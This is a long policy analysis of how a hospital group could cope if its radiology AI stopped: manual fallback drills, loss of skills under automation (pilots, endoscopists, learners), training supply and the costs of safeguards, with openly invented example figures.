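
### Patients in hospitals that went back to paper

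Hospitals often have to work on paper, usually because they have lost all their computers. The effects are probably worse than those of losing AI alone, but they show what can go wrong. Recovery can take months. Ransomware hit Ireland's public health service on 14 May 2021, and the service did not finish recovering its servers until 21 September.

Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 safety reports by staff at an American hospital system and found 76 about periods when electronic records were down. Nearly half involved laboratory tests, and many involved confusion over patients' identities. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff either had no procedure for working without the computers or did not follow the one they had. Only 28% described a procedure that worked. Staff are more likely to report problems than downtime that goes smoothly, so these figures probably exaggerate how often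 procedures fail. They still show that staff do not always follow written procedures.

The best estimate of deaths comes from Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, who studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They looked at patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who were already in hospital when an attack began and so could not easily go elsewhere. Normally about 3 in 100 such patients die in hospital, but during an attack the figure rose to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the period.

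The hospital group cannot use this evidence to estimate how many patients would be harmed if only its scan-reading AI stopped, because its doctors would still have electronic records, laboratory results and prescriptions. The evidence does suggest checking first how departments pass information to each other. Even if a radiologist reads a scan correctly, the patient may be harmed if the paper report goes to the wrong ward.

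### Drills

Staff need to practise the procedure before they depend on it. The hospital group could start with one radiologist working without AI for an hour, then try half a day with the whole department, and eventually run a full-day drill once a year. The full-day drill would delay 600 scans, which the two extra radiologists could clear in three days.

The AI could keep drafting reports during the drill while the radiologists worked without seeing them. A supervisor who could see the drafts would step in if one suggested an emergency that nobody had reached yet. This would protect patients, and afterwards the group could compare the two sets of reports. It should measure:

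- the time from the order to the first handwritten report;
- how many scans each radiologist reads, and whether the pace drops during the day;
- the longest wait for an urgent scan;
- reports with wrong or missing patient details;
- findings that the radiologists missed and the AI caught, and the reverse;
- the time it takes to copy the paper reports into the records.

The reading speed would show whether the assumption of 40 scans a day was realistic. At 30 scans a day, the backlog would reach its limit in a little over four days instead of five. Below 25, eight radiologists could not read all the urgent scans, so the group could not cover two absences.

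A drill has to outlast the supplies that staff would use up in a real failure. A two-hour drill at Swanwick would have ended while controllers still had stored flight plans. Even a full-day drill gives little evidence of whether tired radiologists could keep up the same pace on the fifth day.

A useful drill exposes weaknesses while the AI is still there to fall back on. NATS, for example, used a telephone conference system to brief airlines and airports, and on the day it could not cope with the demand. The review panel thought realistic testing should have revealed this beforehand. The hospital is more likely to find such weaknesses if it holds a drill on a public holiday, asks the person who normally gives the order to stay at home, or switches off the sign-in service along with the AI. It can then assign a named person to fix each problem, and repeat that part of the drill a few weeks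 later. If a drill goes perfectly, the organisers should consider making the next one harder.

Some weaknesses appear only when several organisations practise together. An inquiry into an earlier NATS failure, in December 2014, criticised the lack of planning and coordination for major incidents. Airlines and airports were again poorly prepared for the failure nearly nine years later, and the Civil Aviation Authority's panel recommended regular joint rehearsals. These rehearsals would need repeating because staff and systems change.

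### The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies that use AI to help run power stations, water systems and other physical equipment. It comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the American, Australian, British and German cyber security agencies. Much of the advice concerns what should happen when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

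The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anybody notices it. They are especially wary of large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies ask operators to make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before they stop using it, and their safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace it. The agencies also suggest asking vendors whether a product can run without a constant internet connection, and specifying when the operator may switch off its AI features.

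The hospital could also use conventional automation as a middle step between the AI and manual work. A simple program that sorted scans by the doctor's urgency mark would be far less capable than the AI, but it would run on an ordinary computer and save somebody from sorting paper forms.

The agencies worry that operators who rely heavily on AI could lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend written procedures for all operations and training that keeps operators competent. For example, they suggest teaching staff to check an AI's output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or with their own senses. A hospital could similarly ask radiologists to look at some scans before they see the AI's report.

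The agencies also say that keeping people in the loop maintains their training, but this depends on what those people do. A radiologist who signs 100 AI drafts a day practises spotting errors in drafts but gets little practice at writing a report from scratch.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for how long an operator should be able to run without AI or how often staff should practise, although the Australian agency's separate CI Fortify guidance uses a planning period of three months of isolation. An operator could follow the AI guidance and still have a fallback that lasts only a few hours. The agencies' insistence that operators be able to return to working without AI is valuable, but each operator has to set its own standard and test whether it can meet it.

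### Work that people cannot take back

Some jobs involve too much work to do by hand. NATS told the review's panel that typing in flight plans at 80% of the system's capacity would take about 200 extra staff, working shifts around the clock for the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expected that much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that a manual replacement on this scale was not justified, but asked NATS to look for ways to keep more traffic moving.

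The hospital group would have the same difficulty if its AI were unavailable for a long time. Over 90 days, its prepared procedure would leave 54,000 scans unread. To stay within its limit of 3,000 unread scans, the group would need about 25 radiologists reading by hand instead of ten.

Other work is too fast for people to do by hand. Suppose a bank's AI checks 500 card payments a second for fraud. If a clerk needed a minute for each, the bank would need 30,000 clerks working at once, and customers would still have to wait at the till. The bank would have to fall back on simple rules, such as refusing large payments from unfamiliar places. It would suffer more fraud and turn away more honest customers, but most payments would go through.

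Manual work also becomes impossible when the equipment or records it requires are gone. Ukraine's engineers could close the breakers because the substations still had manual controls. A company that replaced such controls with equipment that accepted only remote commands would immediately lose its fallback, probably without recording the loss. A clinic would also lose its fallback if it relied on an AI to store its doctors' reasons for choosing treatments and stopped keeping written records. Knowledge of the machines can disappear too. The panel understood that the staff who know NATS's existing flight-data systems would have retired by 2030, when NATS plans to replace the systems. The replacement is already 15 years late, and any further delay could leave NATS running systems that hardly anyone on its staff understands.

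If people cannot take over the work, the organisation needs a safe way to stop. NATS did this by keeping aircraft on the ground, and a hospital might do it by sending patients elsewhere, though that moves the burden to other hospitals. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego after a ransomware attack on neighbouring hospitals in May 2021. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. Those departments still had working computers. If every hospital in a city used the same AI and it stopped, they would all be trying to send patients to each other.

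## Keeping people skilled in work that AI now does

The manual procedure works only if radiologists who have spent years checking an AI's reports can still write their own. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why they might not. It concerns chemical plants and similar factories, where a computer runs the process and a person watches, ready to take over. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes emergencies. But the operator no longer gets daily practice, and needs more skill than usual because the process is already going wrong when they take over. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise on real failures.

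Automation can cause three losses. An experienced person's skill fades without use. A beginner who starts after the automation arrives may never learn the skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have. People may also lose the ability to judge when to take over, even if they could still do the work.

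A fading skill is the easiest of these to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains that people start doing worse on assessments they used to pass, and that bringing back the practice can, in principle, fix this. When a radiologist learned the job with AI, the hospital has no earlier score to compare with, so it might not discover any missing skills until the AI stopped working.

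### How unused skills fade

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising when something was wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review, which also found that skills depending on thinking or accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Reading a medical scan is mostly perception and judgement, so a radiologist has more reason to worry about losing skill than a pilot who only needs to hold a plane steady.

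Airline pilots fly every week, but automation does most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this had affected 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew a simulator at a NASA research centre with different amounts of automation switched off. The researchers also disabled some instruments without warning the pilots, and turned off the system that would normally have reported the fault.

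The pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact. During the descent towards the airport, they missed 11 of 48 speed targets when steering by hand and 4 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did much worse at the mental work that the flight computer normally does.

| Task | Result among the 16 pilots |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon without the flight computer | 15 succeeded |
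| Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 failed |
| Stay above the minimum height on the approach | 3 went too low |
| Complete all the navigation without a significant error | 1 succeeded |
| Cope with a faulty altimeter | All noticed a problem, but 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| Cope with false airspeed readings | All noticed a problem, but 15 set off the stall warning |

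All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacon early in their careers, and none still practised it. Their skill had probably faded, but the study cannot prove this because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that still navigated by hand. Gan and Gan describe other evidence that recent practice matters. In a simulator test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did.

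### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether an examination used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

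The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

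The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites other researchers' published objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds, that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and that the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. Budzyń and colleagues add that Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more hurried or seen different patients.

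Another result in the paper raises doubts that skill loss is the whole explanation. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found unaided before. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also lower both rates if the AI made up for only part of it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

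If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Scheduled practice without AI may therefore not be enough to prevent such a fall, because the Polish doctors already did far more unaided work than any hospital would schedule.

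A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

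| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI use had ended, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may be temporary. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians, to whom the AI made no measurable difference, paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced group had well over a year of extra practice between the first period and the last, which could hide a loss. The trial's margin of error for the experienced doctors also allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

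*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning by Pedersen and colleagues, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. It also cites a study in which doctors' detection without AI held steady over three years. A hospital therefore has no good estimate of how much skill its own radiologists will lose, and would do better to test them than to rely on a figure from either study.

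### Learning with an AI at hand

Experiments on beginners are easier to run because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and all of them then took a quiz without AI.

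Anthropic, which published the research, reported that the AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which test whether a programmer can tell that code is wrong and why. The Decoder reported that programmers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand it.

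Scores varied widely among the programmers who used the AI. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial does not show what the two groups would have known after a year on the job.

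In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, some with help from an AI. After the AI was removed, those who had used it solved slightly fewer problems than the others (71% against 77%). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect who needed help.

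Some trials found no loss of skill or learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which ChatGPT improved the essays of a group of 117 students but made no detectable difference to what they learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another in which people did better with AI, and neither better nor worse after it was taken away.

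AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session did better on a later test taken without it. Access to AI increased what students learned in a session by about a quarter, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the students who gained most had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

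The clearest evidence on how the AI's design affects learning comes from high-school mathematics, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned the type of AI at random. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice sessions but worse in a later exam than pupils who had no AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. All these experiments lasted hours or weeks, so they are weak evidence about a radiologist who trains for years. But they suggest that a beginner who has the AI produce answers is likely to learn less than one who uses it to understand them.

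### Knowing when to take over

People who still have a skill can use it too late if they aren't paying attention. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the false airspeed readings. The study does not establish whether inattention had weakened their skills or whether pilots who found the work harder had stopped paying attention.

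Bainbridge thought that effectively monitoring a reliable machine was close to impossible. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. The person who takes over also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In the plants she knew, operators came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act at once has no time for this.

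People who rely on a decision aid also tend to miss whatever it misses. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that experts do this too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment on breast-cancer screening in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

The hospital group can check for this by occasionally putting old scans with known results into the ordinary queue, some with a deliberately wrong draft report. An unaided reading test would not reveal whether a radiologist signs wrong drafts. A supervisor would have to remove the reports on these scans before they reached anybody's records. The group should not do this too often, since Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a machine if somebody artificially raises its failure rate.

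Skill also gives people confidence. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill means to people, and noted that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Staff without that confidence might hesitate to switch off a faulty AI, and their managers might hesitate to refuse a supplier's terms.

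### Five ways to keep the skill

The remedies differ in which loss they address and in how good the evidence for them is.

| Remedy | Loss it mainly addresses | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Fading skill | Recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill | May not restore attention |
| Simulators | Fading skill, especially for rare cases | Better than ordinary clinical training for some skills | Nobody can simulate an unknown fault |
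| AI that coaches | Skill never learned | Avoided most of the harm in school mathematics | No proven gain over learning without AI |
| A small expert reserve | Fading skill across the organisation | A mathematical model | Too few people for a large workload |
| Protected training posts | Skill never learned | Indirect | Cost salaries every year |

**Scheduled work without AI.** Aviation has tried this the longest. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual flying errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots maintained their manual skills and could not readily tell how often they flew manually. Most of the 16 pilots in the 747 study sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice, but only two ever switched off the steering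 guidance as well.

The binding rules cover less than the advice does. An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This maintains hand-flying skills, which last well anyway, but does little for navigation and fault diagnosis, where Casner and colleagues found the worst problems. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly arrivals and departures manually and to handle unreliable airspeed readings.

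American nuclear regulators require a reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must do 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also practise specified emergencies and take an operating test every year. The test matters because operators may learn little from shifts on which nothing goes wrong.

If each of the hospital group's ten radiologists reads by hand for one day a month, each reads 40 scans that day instead of signing 100. The group then handles 60 fewer scans on each of 120 practice days a year, a total of 7,200, or about 2% of its yearly 365,000. If only one radiologist practises at a time, the other nine can make up the difference by signing seven more reports each that day. The group can also split the practice day into shorter sessions without reducing the number of scans any further.

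The benefit of practice appears when the AI stops. If unpractised radiologists could read only 15 scans a day, ten of them would read 150 on the first day and leave 50 urgent scans unread. Their pace would recover with use, but perhaps not quickly enough. Even if each radiologist read one more scan each day than the day before, 150 urgent scans would be waiting at the end of the fifth day, and the group would have broken its rule that no urgent scan may wait more than a day.

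Nobody has shown that one day a month is enough for a radiologist. That is 24 hours a quarter, less than half of what a reactor operator must work. The group could begin with one day a month, time each radiologist on every practice day, and add days if the pace drops. It should use urgent scans for practice, since radiologists would have to read those in a real stop.

Practice also needs feedback. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether they were right. After finishing a report, the radiologist could compare it with the AI's draft. If each comparison took two minutes, a radiologist would read 34 scans on a practice day instead of 40, which would reduce the group's yearly total by roughly another 700 scans. Some of the AI's drafts will be wrong, so a colleague should settle serious disagreements between the radiologist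 and the AI.

A simulator for radiologists needs little more than a screen and a collection of old scans whose results the hospital knows. If each radiologist practised on old scans for twelve days a year, the group would report 12,000 fewer scans, compared with 7,200 fewer if they practised on new ones, because practice on old scans produces no usable reports. But the instructor can choose the cases. If a dangerous finding appears in one scan in 200, a radiologist reading 480 new scans a year without AI would see it two or three times, whereas a single day on old scans could include it ten times.

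Gan and Gan cite a review showing that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. The evidence from aviation is more mixed. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised recognising strange instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge advised using simulators to teach general strategies, since a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. The hospital should therefore change its set of old scans regularly, because the radiologists will otherwise learn those particular scans.

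**AI that coaches.** The hospital could hide the AI's draft until the radiologist has written down a finding, or have the AI ask questions before it gives an answer. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier research shows that such restricted assistants can prevent losses but have not yet produced better results than learning without AI. They could therefore help a trainee who will have AI at hand anyway, but they don't replace unaided practice. Most of the evidence comes from students and may not apply to specialists with twenty years' experience. Coaching also takes extra time on every case, so busy staff will be tempted to skip it.

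An organisation could keep a small expert reserve by giving a few people frequent practice instead of giving everyone a little. Suppose two of the ten radiologists read by hand one day a week and the other eight never do. The group would lose 6,240 scans a year, almost as many as if all ten read by hand one day a month. If the AI stopped, the two could read 80 scans a day between them and the other eight could read 15 each, or 120. Together they would just cover the 200 urgent scans, with no spare capacity if anybody was ill. Ten practised radiologists could read 400 a day.

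A reserve makes more sense when the hard part is diagnosing the problem, not handling the volume of work. One engineer who understands an old system can tell fifty others what to do, as NATS found when it finally reached the manufacturer in 2023. The hospital might keep two experts for the most difficult scans and still give everyone else a day of practice each month.

Gan and Gan model mathematically how much checking skill an organisation keeps in reserve when an automated checker does most of the work. In one calculation, people working with the best checker catch 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% for those with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker has little reason to pay for practice, and when the checker fails, its people catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest. Guaranteeing that people who work with the best checker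 would catch at least half of the errors when it fails adds about 15% to their organisation's total cost of training and mistakes.

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any real workplace, but one result is still useful in an emergency. If staff wrongly flagged 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors without any extra skill. A hospital whose radiologists are out of practice could similarly ask them to send more doubtful cases for a second opinion, though this would lead to more unnecessary appointments.

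**Protected training posts.** Trainees normally learn on simple cases, which are also the easiest to give to an AI, so the hospital could set some aside for them. Suppose two trainees each read 15 ordinary scans a day without AI, and a radiologist spends four minutes checking each scan. The checking takes two hours a day, in which the radiologist could have signed 25 AI reports. Because the trainees read 30 scans, the department loses no output, and its only added expense is their salaries. The trainees' mistakes are the greater difficulty, and the hospital may want the AI to run a silent check on their reports after the radiologist has signed them.

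Rules rarely require organisations to keep people skilled in work that AI now does. Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

### The supply of future experts

Scheduled practice maintains the skills people already have, but those people will retire. A hospital, for example, will then need others who learned to read scans without AI.

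A long training period makes a skill gap hard to close. Gan and Gan consider an organisation that loses 10% of its skill each period and whose new training takes four periods to have an effect. To avoid a shortfall in the meantime, they calculate, it must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. A hospital group that needed ten radiologists able to work unaided, lost a tenth of them each year and took four years to train a replacement would have to start with 14. If it had exactly ten, stopped training and resumed only when the first one left, it would be short for years.

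Knowledge can disappear between generations even without AI. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported on Fogbank, a classified material the country needed to refurbish its nuclear warheads. The government had made it in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with the relevant expertise had since retired or left. Engineers had to relearn how to make it, which delayed the refurbishment.

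Apprenticeship can also fail when trainees are still present. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, compared traditional surgery with surgery by remote-controlled robot in American teaching hospitals. In traditional operations, the senior surgeon needs the trainee's hands. With the robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything from a console, and most trainees spent their time watching. A minority became skilled anyway, largely by practising in ways that their hospitals didn't officially approve. The robots were not AI, but using them took practice away from trainees, as giving simple scans to a machine does, and the hospitals didn't change their official training programmes in response.

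*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming practice and contest website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, suggests that AI slows some people's learning more than others'. Most users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those who had reached the elite international contests, where AI is forbidden. One explanation is that the contests admit people who use AI to practise more and screen out those who use it to avoid practising. The study cannot confirm this, because it is observational and infers AI use from patterns in online records. If the explanation is right, an unaided exam before trainees qualify would help a hospital find out which of them have learned to read scans.

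A hospital can only train people it hires. Economists disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had begun to reduce entry-level work. In August of that year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using records from the large American payroll company ADP, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations had not suffered the same decline. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI employed fewer junior staff than similar firms that had not, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

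Other studies found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and found that AI chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours. Yale's Budget Lab saw no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Critics of the payroll study pointed out that interest rates had risen sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would hurt young programmers in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms to allow for such shocks, but this only partly answers the objection, because a firm that is cutting costs may stop hiring beginners first.

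These findings can be consistent, since a fall among a small group of young workers might barely change a national average. But none of the studies measured skill. A firm might hire as many beginners as before and let them delegate everything to AI, or hire half as many and train them well. To know whether it would have experts in ten years, a hospital would have to count the people who can pass a test without AI and record their ages.

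## Working out what the safeguards cost

The hospital group has to pay its trainees every year, whether or not the AI ever stops. Every safeguard has a recurring cost like this. Because the cost is certain but the benefit isn't, a manager who has to save money may well cancel the second provider first. To defend it, somebody has to show roughly how much harm it prevents for the money.

### The yearly bill

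The second provider's fee is only part of its cost. The group also has to maintain a second set of connections and prompts, and repeat its tests on old scans whenever the provider changes the model. Pandey and Singh point out that AI providers also differ in their prices, abilities and limits on requests. A gateway can hide some of these differences from the hospital's other software, but somebody has to maintain it.

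There appear to be no independent figures from 2025 or 2026 for the cost of using two AI providers, and companies that sell gateways benefit from making it look cheap. The amounts in the table are therefore invented, like the rest of the hospital example.

| Safeguard | What the group pays for | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider, ready but idle | Reserved capacity (£60,000), upkeep of connections and prompts (£50,000), tests and approvals (£40,000) | £150,000 |
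| Openly released model on the group's machines | Hardware, electricity, part of an engineer's time | £90,000 |
| Two radiologists above the current need | Salaries | £240,000 |
| Two training posts | Salaries | £120,000 |

All four would cost £600,000 a year. The practice days would also take about 2% of the radiologists' output, and the yearly drill would delay 600 scans. Few hospitals could afford everything, so the group has to compare the safeguards.

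A weaker backup model also takes up more of radiologists' time if the group uses it every day. Suppose it drafts 50 reports a day, and a radiologist can check 80 of its reports in a day, compared with 100 of the main system's. Checking the 50 reports then takes an extra eighth of a working day, which adds up to about 46 working days a year.

### A rule for a single buyer

A buyer who considers only its own losses should keep a safeguard if:

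yearly cost < chance of a withdrawal in a year × loss that the safeguard avoids

Suppose the group's AI stops for 30 days. With the prepared manual procedure, the radiologists read 400 scans a day and leave 600 late, or 18,000 in all. A second provider that takes over after one day cuts the total to 600, avoiding 17,400 late scans. If such a stop happens once in ten years, that averages 1,740 a year. The second provider costs £150,000 a year, so the group pays about £86 for each late scan avoided.

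Each late scan costs the group only about $30, or a little over £20, in overtime and repeated appointments. The second provider is not worth buying on those costs alone, but the harm to patients may change that. If one scan in 200 contains a dangerous finding, £86 a scan comes to about £17,000 for each dangerous finding reported on time. The doctors would have to judge whether that is worth paying, which depends on how long the patients would otherwise wait.

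The £86 figure gives a one-day wait the same weight as a two-month wait. After a 30-day stop, two extra radiologists signing 100 reports a day each would need 90 days to clear the 18,000 late scans. Together, the scans would wait about 1.08 million days, compared with 1,200 if the second provider takes over. On this measure, the second provider costs about £1.40 for each day of waiting it avoids.

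We can use the same arithmetic to compare safeguards. The two extra radiologists could read 80 more scans a day by hand, or 2,400 over the 30 days. If the group hired them only for emergencies, it would pay £1,000 for each late scan avoided. But they would also be useful in ordinary years, and they could still read scans if a government order stopped every AI.

If the local model takes over after a day and lets the group finish 800 scans a day, it avoids 11,600 late scans, at a cost of about £78 for each one avoided. That is surprisingly good value, but the backlog would still pass the group's limit of 3,000 after about two weeks.

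The British financial regulators' impact tolerances don't depend on probabilities. If the hospital's board is serious about its limit of 3,000, it can't drop the second provider just because a long stop is unlikely. It can still use the rule to find the cheapest way to stay within the limit, or to learn that the limit costs more than the board expected.

### Guessing the probability

The answer changes greatly with the guess about how often a 30-day stop will happen.

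| Frequency of a 30-day stop | Late scans avoided per year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | 8,700 | £17 |
| Once in 5 years | 3,480 | £43 |
| Once in 10 years | 1,740 | £86 |
| Once in 30 years | 580 | £259 |
| Once in 100 years | 174 | £862 |

Experience doesn't narrow the range much. If the group has used AI for four years without a 30-day stop, the yearly chance of one could be close to zero or as high as 53%, because even at 53% there would be a 5% chance of going four years without one. Adding the records of a hundred other hospitals would help estimate the risk of breakdowns, which happen at each hospital more or less separately, but would help much less with the risk of a government order, which would reach all of them on the same day.

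The long stops are also the most likely to affect both providers. If half of them did, adding a second provider would prevent only 870 late scans a year, at a cost of £172 for each one prevented.

Some withdrawals are also deliberate, which makes the benefit of a second provider harder to estimate. Having a backup doesn't change a hospital's chance of being hit by a storm, but a supplier may be less inclined to threaten a customer who could leave. A second provider might therefore reduce the probability of a withdrawal as well as the loss from one, and nobody has the data to say by how much.

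A manager can work backwards instead of estimating a probability. If the doctors think avoiding a late scan is worth £100, the second provider pays for itself if a 30-day stop happens at least once in about twelve years. The board then only has to decide whether it is confident that such stops are rarer than that, which is easier but still a matter of judgement.

### Better terms from the main supplier

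A customer who can switch suppliers may also get a better price. Suppose the group's main contract costs £1 million a year, and the supplier accepts 10% less because the group could switch. The £100,000 saving reduces the net cost of the second provider to £50,000, or £29 for each late scan avoided. A 15% discount would cover the whole cost even if the AI never stopped.

An alternative can work as a threat even if it is more expensive. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, modelled a government that buys a weapon from its developer, when only the developer knows what the weapon costs to make. Under the contracts that cost the government least, a developer who reports high costs loses the production to an alternative supplier that costs even more, which gives the developer a reason to be honest. The threat has to be credible, so a hospital that has never tested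 its second system would probably gain little by threatening to switch to it.

### Benefits and costs to other people

A hospital that compares only its own costs and losses ignores the benefits of its safeguards to its neighbours. The ransomware attack in San Diego, for example, sent many more ambulances to two nearby emergency departments. A better fallback at the attacked hospitals would have spared those departments the extra load at no cost to them. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality, and it is the main reason to expect firms to spend too little on resilience.

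*Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (2024) simulated firms that each choose their own suppliers. The firms used too few suppliers because they ignored how much their choice helped the rest of the chain survive a shock. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) reached a similar result for spending on reliability. Firms deciding separately often leave the network so fragile that a small shock could make production collapse, which a planner who considered everyone's interests would never do.

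The same economic theory also gives reasons to expect firms to spend too much on reliability. Firms may buy reliability to take customers from each other, as *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* acknowledges, and one firm's gain is then partly another's loss. In the model of *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024), firms diversify more than is best for society if their suppliers' failures are rare but closely correlated. AI companies that share data centres and a government could be such suppliers. These models are theoretical, so they cannot establish whether hospitals or banks now spend too little. Underinvestment seems most likely where a failure would harm people who have no say in the contract, such as patients at a neighbouring hospital.

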